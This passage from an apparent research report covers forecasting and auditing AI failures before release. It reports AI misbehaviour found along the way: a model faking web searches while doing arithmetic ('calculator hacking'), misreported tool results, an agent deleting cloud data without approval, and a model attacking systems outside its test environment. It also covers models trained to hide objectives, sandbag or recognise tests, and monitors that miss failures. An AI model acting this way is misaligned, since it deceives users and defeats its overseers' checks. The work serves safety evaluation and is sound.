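
The first forecast would have been very useful, since it gave warning that the rate of a common failure was about to triple. The last three forecasts were below the old model's rates, but the actual rates rose.

### How good the forecasts were

To predict whether a failure would become more or less common, the researchers compared replays of the old and new models. They tested this method against OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are built from real conversations in which earlier models had failed. Across nine kinds of harmful content and three updates, 13 of the 27 failure rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and challenging prompts predicted 7. Three of the six misses by challenging prompts were ties, because the extremism test recorded no failures for any model.

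The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives these results as 92% and 54%, which sounds more precise than 13 cases allow. The cutoff of 1.5 also refers to the actual change, which a developer learns only after release. Over all 27 changes, replay was right in 20 and challenging prompts in 16. On the 14 smaller changes, replay was right in 8 and challenging prompts in 9. Replay seems to predict the direction of large changes well but to do no better than chance on small ones, which matter less.

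OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale between forecast and actual rates, across 60 pairs from three releases. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. A forecaster who assumed that nothing would change would also get a high correlation, because some failures are a hundred times more common than others in every release. In the published rates for GPT-5.4 alone, the forecasts have a correlation of 0.88 with the actual rates, and the old GPT-5.2 rates have a correlation of 0.87. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

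The registered test compared the two more formally. If K of N answers fail and the forecast rate is p, the forecast's score is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

A lower score means the forecast made the observed count less surprising. The replay forecasts scored better than the old rates for 11 of the 20 failures but slightly worse on average, so the researchers found no support for their main hypothesis (p = 0.66). The average depends heavily on a few common failures, and replay would have scored better on average if fabricated facts had been excluded from the list of failures.

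The second registered test compared replay with rates estimated from challenging prompts. Replay did better on six of nine failures (p = 0.047), but the researchers corrected an error in the analysis after seeing the outcomes and do not treat the result as confirmatory. The 6 March forecasts, the only ones made before the release, were not significantly better than either alternative.

Replay was more accurate than assuming no change mainly for failures whose rates changed substantially. It came closer to the actual rate for 8 of the 11 failures whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 more stable ones. A developer can't tell in advance which group a failure belongs to, but can compare the forecast with the old rate and investigate any large difference. For GPT-5.4, this would have drawn attention to misreported tool results, where the forecast was right, and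 to calculator hacking, where the replay had gone badly wrong.

### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. This was the only significant new kind of misaligned behaviour the researchers knew of in ChatGPT traffic during these releases. They later found it by running their audit on a replay of GPT-5.1, so the method would have revealed it before release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one failure, which was fairly common and which the researchers already knew about.

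For GPT-5.4, replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Chance can't explain this gap, since 200,000 answers would contain about 3 cases at the predicted rate and 70 at the actual one. A developer who relied on the forecast would have thought the problem was nearly solved when the failure rate had tripled. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit the method's reliability in its current form.

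### Two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs technically from the live product, or because users of the new model ask for different things. The researchers separated these two causes with an extra replay. After GPT-5.4's release, they had it answer openings from its own conversations again. The users' requests were the same as in real use, so any difference between the replayed and real failure rates had to come from the replay environment or from chance. They then compared this replay with the original forecast, which used the same model and environment but took its openings from GPT-5.2 conversations.

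In an invented example, a failure occurs 20 times per 100,000 answers in real use, 10 times when the model replays its own conversations, and 15 times when it replays older ones. The replay environment halves the rate, and starting from older conversations then raises it by half. These two errors partly cancel, so the forecast of 15 is too low by a factor of only 1.33.

The environment caused most of the largest errors in the actual results. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was generating answers with different software from the live product's, which they have since corrected. They also found that failure rates often varied more from week to week under the same model than from one model to the next. Changes to the product's instructions may explain some of this variation, but the variation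 is still a reason to sample the most recent conversations.

For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model in July, OpenAI changed its procedure to compare a replay of the new model with a replay of the old one, so that faults common to both would largely cancel. When GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. But the software had changed so much since the previous report that OpenAI could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against the outcomes. To complete the fifth step, a developer has to keep the old replay software and graders until the outcomes are known.

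### The smallest rate that replay can detect

OpenAI has published two limits on the failure rates it can detect, and they measure different things. The paper's limit, about 0.003% or 1 in 35,000, applies to new kinds of failure. After release, the researchers audited about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations. A failure at that rate would appear 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The researchers assumed that they would notice any new kind of failure that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds. The chance of missing any new kind at least that common is then at most 10 × 0.5%, or 5%. The audit found no new kinds, so if these assumptions hold, we can be at least 95% confident that GPT-5.4 had no new kind of misaligned behaviour more common than 1 in 35,000.

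OpenAI's post about the method gives the other figure, 1 in 200,000, as the rate below which the company does not expect its experiments to measure a behaviour. The limit is probably 1 in 200,000 because OpenAI sampled about 200,000 conversations from each of the first three releases. A failure that rare would appear once on average in such a sample, and 37% of the time it would not appear at all. So 1 in 200,000 is roughly the rate at which a known failure starts to show up, and estimating its rate would take many more replays. A much rarer failure, such as one in 10 million conversations, would usually not appear even in a million replays.

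### What the replays leave out

The ChatGPT sample included only users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and use through other companies' software. For the health assistant, a similar rule would exclude every conversation in which a patient uploads a photograph of a prescription. If the assistant misreads the labels in those photographs, r is zero for that failure. The openings also come from people who were using the old model. If only the new model can book appointments, the sample will contain few booking requests.

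In each replay, the new model writes only one answer, and the old model wrote all the earlier ones. Suppose a new model gradually encourages a patient's false belief over thirty messages. In the replay, it joins a conversation started by a more careful model, so there may be little false belief for it to encourage. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts. That result may not apply to failures that build up slowly, which make up a small part of ordinary traffic.

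Replaying conversations is riskier when the model uses tools. A coding agent may read files, run programs and change a database hundreds of times in one task, and letting an unreleased model repeat this on live systems could cause the damage that the evaluation is meant to predict. For about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI's own staff, the researchers instead used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. They gave this simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to some services. They then used a third model to judge which runs were real. It picked the simulated run as the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked these resources and 49.5% when it had them, where 50% is chance. In later system cards, with newer models as both agent and judge, the figure was about 42%.

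There is some evidence that these coding forecasts work. Replays suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. OpenAI reports finding increases of similar size when it monitored its staff's real use of the model.

### The same grader before and after

The comparison in step five shows whether the forecast matches the failure rate measured after release. Both could still be wrong when they match, because the same grader produced both and may miss the same failures each time. Experts still need to check a sample of the grader's verdicts.

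New kinds of failure are especially hard to grade. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test of the model that monitors its coding agents. The monitor rates the severity of each case from 0 to 4, and people mainly review cases rated 3 or 4. To imitate a failure that nobody had listed, OpenAI took cases rated 3 and removed the relevant kind of failure from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still rated 95% of them at least 2, but fewer than half at 3, so most would have fallen below the level that people usually review.

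Graders also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, to judge whether it meant to deceive. A model that reveals less in its reasoning may therefore look better behaved than it is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports replays of 54,218 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. The difference is too large to be chance, but the card also reports that Astra's reasoning is often shorter and contains less evidence of misbehaviour, so some of the improvement may come from failures that the monitor could no longer detect.

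### Whether the model recognises the replay

A test built from real conversations should give a model fewer signs that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read transcripts of its own behaviour and classify each as real use or an evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replays as evaluations, compared with 98.9 to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests. Many of the traditional tests had obvious giveaways, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file named "solution".

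*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* also reports how often the model's chain of thought included reasoning about oversight or grading. This appeared in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.08% of replays and between 0.8% and 76% of answers in traditional tests, depending on the test. In a forum discussion of the paper, one reply suggests that tool errors and unexpected changes to files prompt suspicion of a test, and that this explains the slightly lower rates in replays.

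These results are for one model in ordinary chats. In the September coding replays, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Astra may be more suspicious in general, or better at noticing simulated tools. When OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model had voiced suspicion, Astra still drew about 57% fewer flags at severity 3 than Sol, so voiced suspicion does not explain its better result, though unvoiced suspicion could have contributed.

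### Replays with public conversations

All of these forecasts come from OpenAI, which also developed the models and the graders. Outside evaluators can't repeat the main test without its private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users received free access to ChatGPT models and agreed to publication. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with three GPT-5 models. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. Forecasts from WildChat were right about which of two models would do better on a given failure 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

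*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish a failure that occurs once in 100 answers from one that occurs once in 100,000, but not to detect a doubling in a rate. Errors were about 37 times larger for six failures that involve tools or longer tasks, such as misreporting tool results. WildChat contains few such tasks, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages. The replays still revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to that in real use.

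Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought either. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, probably because a grader who sees only a confident answer can't tell that the model was uncertain.

Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and had an OpenAI model judge the answers. They could compare the resulting ranking of 11 of the models with one from Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for testing alignment, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. This suggests that both methods measure a real difference between the models, but the difference may be in general quality rather than dangerous behaviour. An outside evaluator could reasonably use WildChat to compare models on ordinary chat failures.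 Forecasts of actual failure rates from WildChat are less certain for other companies' models, because the researchers could check them only against OpenAI's data.

### Using replay alongside the other evaluations

With replay, a developer no longer has to release a model to get a large sample of its answers to real users' questions. The invented health assistant has a million conversations a month, and in 1,000 of them an emergency comes up late. If users send five messages per conversation on average, 200,000 randomly chosen messages will include about 40 of these emergencies. If the assistant misses one in ten and the grader recognises half of the misses, replay has an 86% chance of recording at least one miss, compared with 10% for the clinicians' reading and 99% for the role-plays, whose writers already had late emergencies in mind. The replays would also include messages that give a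 child's age in months, which nobody had put in the dose test.

Once a failure is on the list, the developer can search the logs for suitable openings instead of sampling at random. Even if the assistant missed only one late emergency in 1,000, replaying all 1,000 from one month would give a 39% chance of recording a miss, compared with 4% for the 50 role-plays. The search may leave out patients who describe their symptoms in unusual ways, so the developer still needs the random sample. Williams and colleagues similarly suggest oversampling risky openings and correcting for the oversampling afterwards.

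Replay cannot replace tests of situations that ordinary users seldom create. In the coding replays, 0.063% of Astra's runs were flagged at severity 3 or above. The UK's AI Security Institute gave the same model difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to be on by accident. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked systems outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it might behave differently on real systems. Replaying more everyday coding tasks would not show whether it does, because few of them put a model in a similar situation.

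## Measuring what each evaluation misses and where the misses overlap

The failure-by-instrument table needs estimates of how well each instrument detects each failure. The estimates in the health example were invented, but evaluators can measure each instrument's miss rate by planting known failures and recording which instruments find them, or by running today's instruments on past incidents. Evaluators can also compare the failures that different instruments have found to estimate how many failures no instrument found. To judge a combination, they also need to know how often its instruments miss the same failures.

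### Planted failures

Some failures are easy to plant. The developer of the health assistant could run a copy on a server that corrupts text, or instruct the copy to confirm whatever users believe. Teams of reviewers then examine the copy without knowing what is wrong with it. If five of eight teams find the fault, the estimated miss rate for that fault is 3/8.

Researchers can plant a tendency in the model itself by training it to misbehave in a known way, and they call the result a model organism. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to over 99%, and the teams cannot repeat the exercise once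 they know the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could identify hidden behaviours in 56 models. Each model was a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had one of 14 hidden behaviours and was trained not to admit it. The investigator could chat with each model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It made 16 attempts per model with each set of tools. Each attempt ended with ten guesses and counted as a success if any of them was right. This scoring is generous, because a real investigator would also have to follow up the wrong guesses.

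With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. Transcripts from Petri, the automated testing tool, lowered this to 30.9%. These figures are averages, and two of the behaviours showed opposite results.

| Planted behaviour | Found with chat alone | Found with chat and Petri |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 attempts | 41 of 64 |
| Withholds information that might lead to harm to animals | 60 of 64 | 37 of 64 |

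The best tool, which had another model write varied openings for the tested model to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. But good evidence did not always help. One model grew more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, and the investigator mistook this for flattery even though the Petri summaries described it correctly. A miss rate therefore includes mistakes by both the tool and whoever interprets its output.

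The researchers checked that each model showed its behaviour in scenarios designed to bring it out. The results therefore mainly measure whether an investigator reaches the right circumstances and recognises the failure (r and s in the earlier formula). Evaluators still have to calculate how many trials they need for a failure that occurs in only 1 of 10,000 suitable conversations.

Badly planted flaws can also distort the miss rate. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model looked for planted flaws in models that make medical predictions. Before the first run, the researchers noticed that error messages exposed the software layer that added the flaws, which would have made the language model look better at finding them than it was. They also found that one flaw reversed the influence of a factor that had almost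 none, so there was hardly anything to detect. They hid the layer, replaced the flaw and set a minimum effect for the others. They had already settled the answer key and the judging rules, so nobody could adjust either to suit the results.

### How closely planted failures resemble natural ones

How easily an evaluation finds a planted failure depends heavily on how the failure was planted. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on documents that describe the behaviour and others on conversations that demonstrate it, then used two methods to train the models not to confess. Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% on the hardest. The ranking of the tools also changed. On the hardest models, 9 of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

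Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, controlled for the possibility that the easier models simply misbehaved more often. They trained 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Tools that read the models' internal activations still found the quirk much more easily in some of these models than in others. It was often hardest to find when the researchers had worked it into the model's original training data, which is probably closer to how a natural failure arises than a separate round of training.

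This suggests that many planted failures are too easy to find, but planting can also make failures too hard to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined published models trained to give yes-or-no decisions about buying a car. One of them gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision, which made the hidden rule harder to discover. In another set of 19 models, a tool that translates activations into words recovered the planted quirk better from models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76).

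This damage could also mislead human reviewers, who may notice the broken prose and miss the planted fault. Wang and colleagues suggest repairing a damaged model by blending it with the original. Each weight in the blend is (1 − q) times the original weight plus q times the trained one, so a lower q restores more of the model's ordinary abilities but also weakens the planted behaviour. They applied this to models with biases in medical reasoning, such as choosing low doses for Asian patients. They also checked how often a model gave the biased answer when the question didn't mention the patient's ethnicity, since a model that chooses low doses for everyone has a different fault.

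Much of this evidence comes from tools that read activations, so it applies less directly to tests and reviewers that work only from the answers. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that natural failures may be spread more diffusely through a model than planted ones. An instrument that misses an obvious planted failure probably has a real blind spot, but even if it finds the planted failure, it may still miss a natural one of the same kind. Evaluators should plant each failure in at least two ways, and should not treat the results as estimates of miss rates in real use.

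### Back-testing on past incidents

Past incidents are real failures, so their realism is not in doubt. Evaluators can use them in a back-test, running today's instruments on the version of the system that failed and counting how many of the incidents those instruments would have caught. Anthropic back-tested its code review after the Claude Code faults of spring 2026, and Williams and colleagues did much the same when they searched a replay of GPT-5.1 for calculator hacking.

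The main danger in a back-test is hindsight. After an incident, developers usually add a test for it, and that test will catch the same incident in a back-test. A model used as a grader may also have been trained on news reports about the incident. Evaluators should count only incidents that came to light after they last changed the evaluation and after the grader's training data ends. They also need to have kept the old version of the system, including its instructions and software.

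These rules leave few incidents. If an instrument catches 12 of 20, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. The incidents are also a biased sample because somebody had to notice each one. If users reported 15 of the 20, for example, user reports would have a 75% catch rate because those reports put the incidents in the sample, and a comparison with closed-book tests would be biased against the tests. The sample also leaves out failures that every instrument missed and no user reported, so a back-test cannot reveal the blind spots that all of them share.

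### How much a second instrument adds

Suppose that instrument A misses failure i with probability aᵢ and instrument B misses it with probability bᵢ. If they work separately, both miss that failure with probability aᵢ × bᵢ. The chance that both miss a randomly chosen failure is the average of these products over all failures, which equals

(average of a) × (average of b) + covariance of a and b

*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) derived this result for methods of finding software faults. The covariance is positive if failures that are hard for A to find also tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B.

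In the invented cases below, each instrument misses 20% of failures on average.

| Weaknesses | Product of averages | Covariance | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each misses every failure 20% of the time | 4% | 0 | 4% |
| Both miss 35% in the same half of the failures and 5% in the other | 4% | +2.25% | 6.25% |
| A misses 35% in one half and 5% in the other, and B the reverse | 4% | −2.25% | 1.75% |

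Adding evaluation B always helps, but it leaves more than three times as many failures undetected when its weaknesses match those of evaluation A as when they are opposite. Two evaluations are complementary when the covariance between their miss rates is negative.

If evaluators run the same instrument twice, a and b are identical and the covariance becomes the variance of a, which is never negative. A second run therefore adds at most what an independent instrument would, and it adds less whenever some failures are harder to find than others. Littlewood and colleagues explain that a failure the first run missed is probably hard for this method to find, so the second run will probably miss it too.

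The two behaviours in the AuditBench table show how large this effect can be. On average, the investigator missed them in 40% of attempts with chat alone and in 39% with Petri. If attempts on the same behaviour succeed or fail independently, two attempts with chat alone would both miss 27% of the time, because chat is so poor at finding the agreeable model. One attempt with chat alone and one with Petri would both miss only 15% of the time. An evaluator who compared only the averages would see no reason to use Petri. However, Sheshadri and colleagues picked out these two behaviours for their contrast, so the usual benefit is probably smaller.

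The mathematics comes from research on safety-critical software, where engineers sometimes run several versions of a program side by side. In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee showed that even versions written by teams who never communicate will tend to fail together, because some inputs are hard for everyone. For flight-control software, landing in turbulent wind shear is harder than flying level in calm air. In 1989, Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams that have to use different methods. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains that what is difficult with one method may be easy with another, so the versions need not fail together more often than independent ones would. Littlewood and colleagues think this negative covariance in difficulty is more plausible for methods of finding faults than for whole programs.

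The averages can also weight each kind of failure by how often it occurs. Suppose two instruments together miss only 2 of 100 kinds of failure, but those two kinds account for half of all the failures that users encounter. The combination finds 98% of the kinds, yet fixing everything it found would only halve the failure rate. Evaluators can weight by severity in the same way.

### Estimating what nobody has found

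Planting and back-testing require known failures. Capture–recapture, a method that epidemiologists also use to count unrecorded deaths, estimates the number of unknown ones from the overlap between two lists. Suppose experts find 30 kinds of failure, users report 20, and 10 are on both lists. Experts found half of the kinds that users reported. If the two lists are independent, experts probably found about half of all kinds, so there are about 60. In general,

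total = (number on list A × number on list B) / number on both

The two lists contain 40 different kinds of failure, so an estimated total of 60 leaves about 20 that nobody has found. With such small numbers, the estimate has a standard error of about 11, so the true total could easily be 45 or 80.

*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* lists four conditions for the method. The sources must be independent, every case must have the same chance of appearing in a given source, the population must not change, and researchers must match cases correctly between lists. Matching is harder for AI failures than for deaths. An expert may write that the health assistant ignores herbal products while a user complains that it never mentioned St John's wort, and someone has to decide whether these are the same kind of failure. If two of the ten matches above were wrong, the estimate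 of unseen kinds would rise from 20 to 33. Updating the model between the expert review and the user reports would break the condition that the population must not change.

Complementary instruments are deliberately not independent, so assuming independence is a problem. The next table applies the formula to the earlier invented cases, which have 100 kinds of failure and two instruments that each find 80 on average.

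| Weaknesses | Kinds on both lists | Really unseen | Estimated unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None in particular | 64 | 4 | 4 |
| Same half | 66.25 | 6.25 | 2.9 |
| Opposite halves | 61.75 | 1.75 | 5.4 |

The estimate is most reassuring for the worst pair of instruments, because shared weaknesses increase the overlap between their lists, and a larger overlap lowers the estimated number of failures left to find. Opposite weaknesses reduce the overlap and raise the estimate, so the best pair looks the least reassuring. A large overlap is therefore good news only if the evaluator has some other reason to think that the instruments have different weaknesses.

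Two lists alone are not enough to check this. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a Norwegian study, cites the finding that neither independence nor equal chances can be tested directly. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of French health databases, recommends at least three sources. In the example where experts found 30 kinds of failure and users reported 20, suppose a third instrument finds 24 kinds, of which experts had found 12 and users had reported 8. If experts and users were independent, about 4 of the 24 would be on both of their lists. If 7 are on both, experts and users probably share weaknesses, and the estimate of 20 unseen kinds is probably too low.

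When two sources clearly influence each other, evaluators can merge them into one. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* merged two official records of deaths before comparing them with church records. In AI evaluation, this would mean merging user complaints with expert reviews when the experts read conversations that users had complained about.

Software engineers have tried using capture–recapture to estimate how many faults remain in a document after several inspectors have checked it. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* reports that the method's assumptions do not fully hold in this setting and that it underestimates the number of remaining faults. We would expect this underestimate if inspectors overlook the same difficult faults. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* found that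 most studies recommended a version that allows some faults to be harder to find than others, but that the field still lacked experience of using the method in real projects.

With many reviewers or rounds of testing, a formula by Chao estimates the minimum number of kinds of failure still unseen. This minimum is about f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. Twelve kinds seen once and six seen twice would mean at least about 12 more. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) gives this expression as the total number of kinds, but in Chao's method it is the number still unseen. According to the paper, such an estimate covers only what the same sampling process has not yet drawn. If no test includes a photograph of a prescription, the estimate excludes failures that require one.

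A developer may care more about how often users will encounter unseen kinds of failure than about how many such kinds there are. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of failures recorded. If 10 of 500 recorded failures are the only ones of their kind, that chance is about 2%. The result depends on how finely evaluators sort the failures, because narrower categories produce more that appear only once. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies the estimate to the circumstances a system meets in use, treats the choice of categories as a key step. It counts circumstances that have appeared too few times to support a conclusion as well as those that have never appeared.

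The ordinary estimate assumes a fixed sample size. A developer who checks the estimate after every batch of tests and stops as soon as it is low will tend to get an optimistic answer. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an estimator that remains valid no matter when the developer stops, which suits real release decisions better.

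### Why instruments share blind spots

Evaluations often miss the same failures because their designers started from the same list. If the dose questions, the role-play scripts and the reviewers' form all come from one list of failures, none of them is likely to reveal a failure that the list omits. Reynolds (2026) writes in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that three tests built from the same source materials do not provide three independent routes to a conclusion.

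Findings from one evaluation can also narrow the search in the next. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage. In AuditBench, investigators who had read the Petri summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those with chat alone. Half of the investigators with summaries used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which those with chat alone hardly ever raised. This probably explains why Petri made investigators worse at finding behaviours that they would otherwise have noticed. Teams that work in parallel should compare findings only after each has finished its search.

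A shared grader has a similar effect. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) planted flaws in descriptions of climate-policy studies and had a language model assess them. The model caught 86 to 91% of the flaws that were stated in the text but only 45% of those that were omissions. Two instruments that used this grader on an equal mix of both kinds would each miss about a third of the flaws. If their misses were independent, 11% of the flaws would escape both instruments. With the shared grader, at least 16% would escape both, and about a third would if the grader always gave the same flaw the same verdict. Many medical failures are omissions, such as not telling a patient to seek urgent care, so the health assistant's evaluators should check their grader on omissions separately.

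Using another company's model may not make the second grader independent. Four other models in the climate-policy study caught between 89% and 100% of the stated flaws, but these rates don't show whether the models missed the same ones. In the study of suicide-risk graders described under expert review, the models agreed well with one another even though one of them often disagreed with clinicians. Evaluators can measure how much two graders' misses overlap by giving both the same planted failures. In a hypothetical test, each grader misses 20 of 200 failures. If their errors were independent, they would share about 2 misses. If they share 12, the pair misses 6% of failures instead of 1%.

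Evaluation awareness can create a blind spot shared by every test before release, however different the tests look. Suppose, in another invented case, that a model recognises every test and hides a fifth of its kinds of failure whenever it does. Two tests each miss 10% of the other kinds, independently of each other. Each test then misses 28% of all kinds. If all their misses were independent, the two tests together would miss about 8%, but they miss about 21%, because the model hides the same 20% from both. A third or fourth test of the same sort would hardly reduce that figure.

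Real models recognise only some tests. Even GPT-6 Astra said it suspected a test in fewer than a tenth of OpenAI's coding replays. Such counts are probably too low because they leave out unvoiced suspicion, and they don't show how often awareness changed the model's behaviour. Questioning a model can also be insufficient. In a 2025 exercise by Taylor and colleagues, cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, investigators with no access to the models' internals could not identify the ones that deliberately underperformed in tests. Kasneci and Kasneci argue that a model's compliance under one form of oversight may not carry over to another with different tools, incentives or monitoring. Monitoring real use is the most obvious complement to pre-release tests, because the circumstances are real.

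Finally, the misses of a test and of human reviewers can be linked because both depend on which system is being assessed. Reynolds describes a hypothetical law firm whose reviewers catch 90% of the defects in drafts by several AI systems. High-scoring systems mostly omit a relevant authority, which is hard to notice, while low-scoring systems mostly invent citations, which any reviewer can catch. The invented numbers below show how misleading the 90% figure can be.

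| System | Defects in 1,000 drafts | Caught by reviewers | Left, if reviewers caught 90% | Really left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 180 | 171 | 18 | 9 |
| Newer | 20 | 9 | 2 | 11 |

Reviewers catch 180 of the 200 defects, so the 90% catch rate is correct overall. The newer system makes a ninth as many mistakes as the older one but leaves a larger number after review. The firm would have to measure the catch rate separately for each system, or at least for each type of defect. Reynolds's case is hypothetical, so it shows only that this can happen. Reynolds also gives a real example of a related danger, trusting a component without testing the whole product. Vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on trusted databases, but a later evaluation found that two of them hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

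### When supporting evidence lowers confidence

Engineers often support a claim that a system is safe with two lines of evidence, or legs. A British defence standard, for example, suggested combining a logical proof that the software is correct with statistical testing. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled such an argument mathematically. In one reasonably plausible case, adding the second leg reduced the doubt about the claim to a third of what it had been. They warn, however, against assuming that two legs which each justify 90% confidence together justify 99%. The proof relies on a specification of what the software should do, and the tests rely on a standard for telling right results from wrong ones. If the specification is wrong, that standard may well be wrong too.

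They also found that a second leg can lower confidence even when its result is entirely favourable. An invented example with the health assistant shows one way this could happen. Before any testing, its evaluators think there is a 90% chance that the assistant is safe and, separately, a 90% chance that their marking guide is sound. The role-play test passes every safe assistant and fails every unsafe one if the guide is sound, but passes every assistant if the guide is defective.

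In 900 of every 1,000 such situations, the assistant is safe and passes. In another 10, the assistant is unsafe and the guide is defective, and the assistant also passes. An assistant that passes therefore has a 10 in 910 chance of being unsafe, or 1.1%.

Next, a grader applies the same guide to a large set of replayed conversations and flags nothing. With a sound guide, this would happen for only half of safe assistants, because the grader often flags a few harmless answers. With a defective guide, it always happens. The 810 situations with a safe assistant and a sound guide therefore fall to 405, while the 90 with a safe assistant and a defective guide and the 10 with an unsafe assistant all remain. The probability that the assistant is unsafe is now 10 in 505, or 2.0%. The clean result has nearly doubled this probability because it is evidence that the guide is defective.

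Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether this happens when real experts judge real systems. In the example, the evaluators could avoid it by writing a separate guide for the replays. If that guide also has a 10% chance of being defective, independently of the first, the same clean result lowers the doubt from 1.1% to about 0.2%.

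## Combining the results and deciding when they disagree

Once the evaluators have their results and know roughly what each instrument misses, someone has to decide whether to release the system. The decision is easy when every instrument detects the same problem. But when a failure is rare, usually most instruments give good results and one gives a bad result, because most of them can't detect the failure.

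### Five ways to combine results

Averaging scores makes sense only if they all measure the same thing on the same scale, and if a good score on one test makes up for a bad score on another. In an invented example, evaluators use four tests to rate the health assistant's risk from 0 to 10. It gets 8 on the role-plays because it missed several emergencies, and 0 on the other three tests because they contain no emergencies. The average is 2. If the evaluators add a fifth test without emergencies and it also gives a score of 0, the average falls to 1.6, although they have learned nothing new about emergencies.

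Taking the worst result avoids this dilution. It still requires a common scale, and the combined result depends entirely on one score, which may come from the smallest sample. A safe system with a 5% chance of a bad score on each of ten independent tests has a 40% chance of at least one bad score. The rule also misses any failure that all the tests miss.

Under a third rule, any serious finding blocks release. The results need no common scale, because a missed heart attack blocks release however well the assistant did on doses. But the chance of a finding depends on how hard the evaluators look. Suppose an assistant gives a wrong dose once in 20,000 questions, which is half the tolerable rate in the health example. A test of 2,000 questions would block it about 10% of the time and a test of 20,000 would block it 63% of the time, so a developer could improve its chances of release by testing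 less. The rule should therefore fix the size of the test and the permitted number of failures together. With 20,000 questions and a limit of four wrong doses, this assistant would pass 99.6% of the time, while one that gave wrong doses at five times the tolerable rate would fail 97% of the time. The developer should still correct every wrong dose it finds.

Bayesian updating takes account of what each instrument could have detected. The evaluators start with the odds that the system has a certain failure, then update them for each result:

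odds after = odds before × (chance of this result if the system has the failure) / (chance of this result if it does not)

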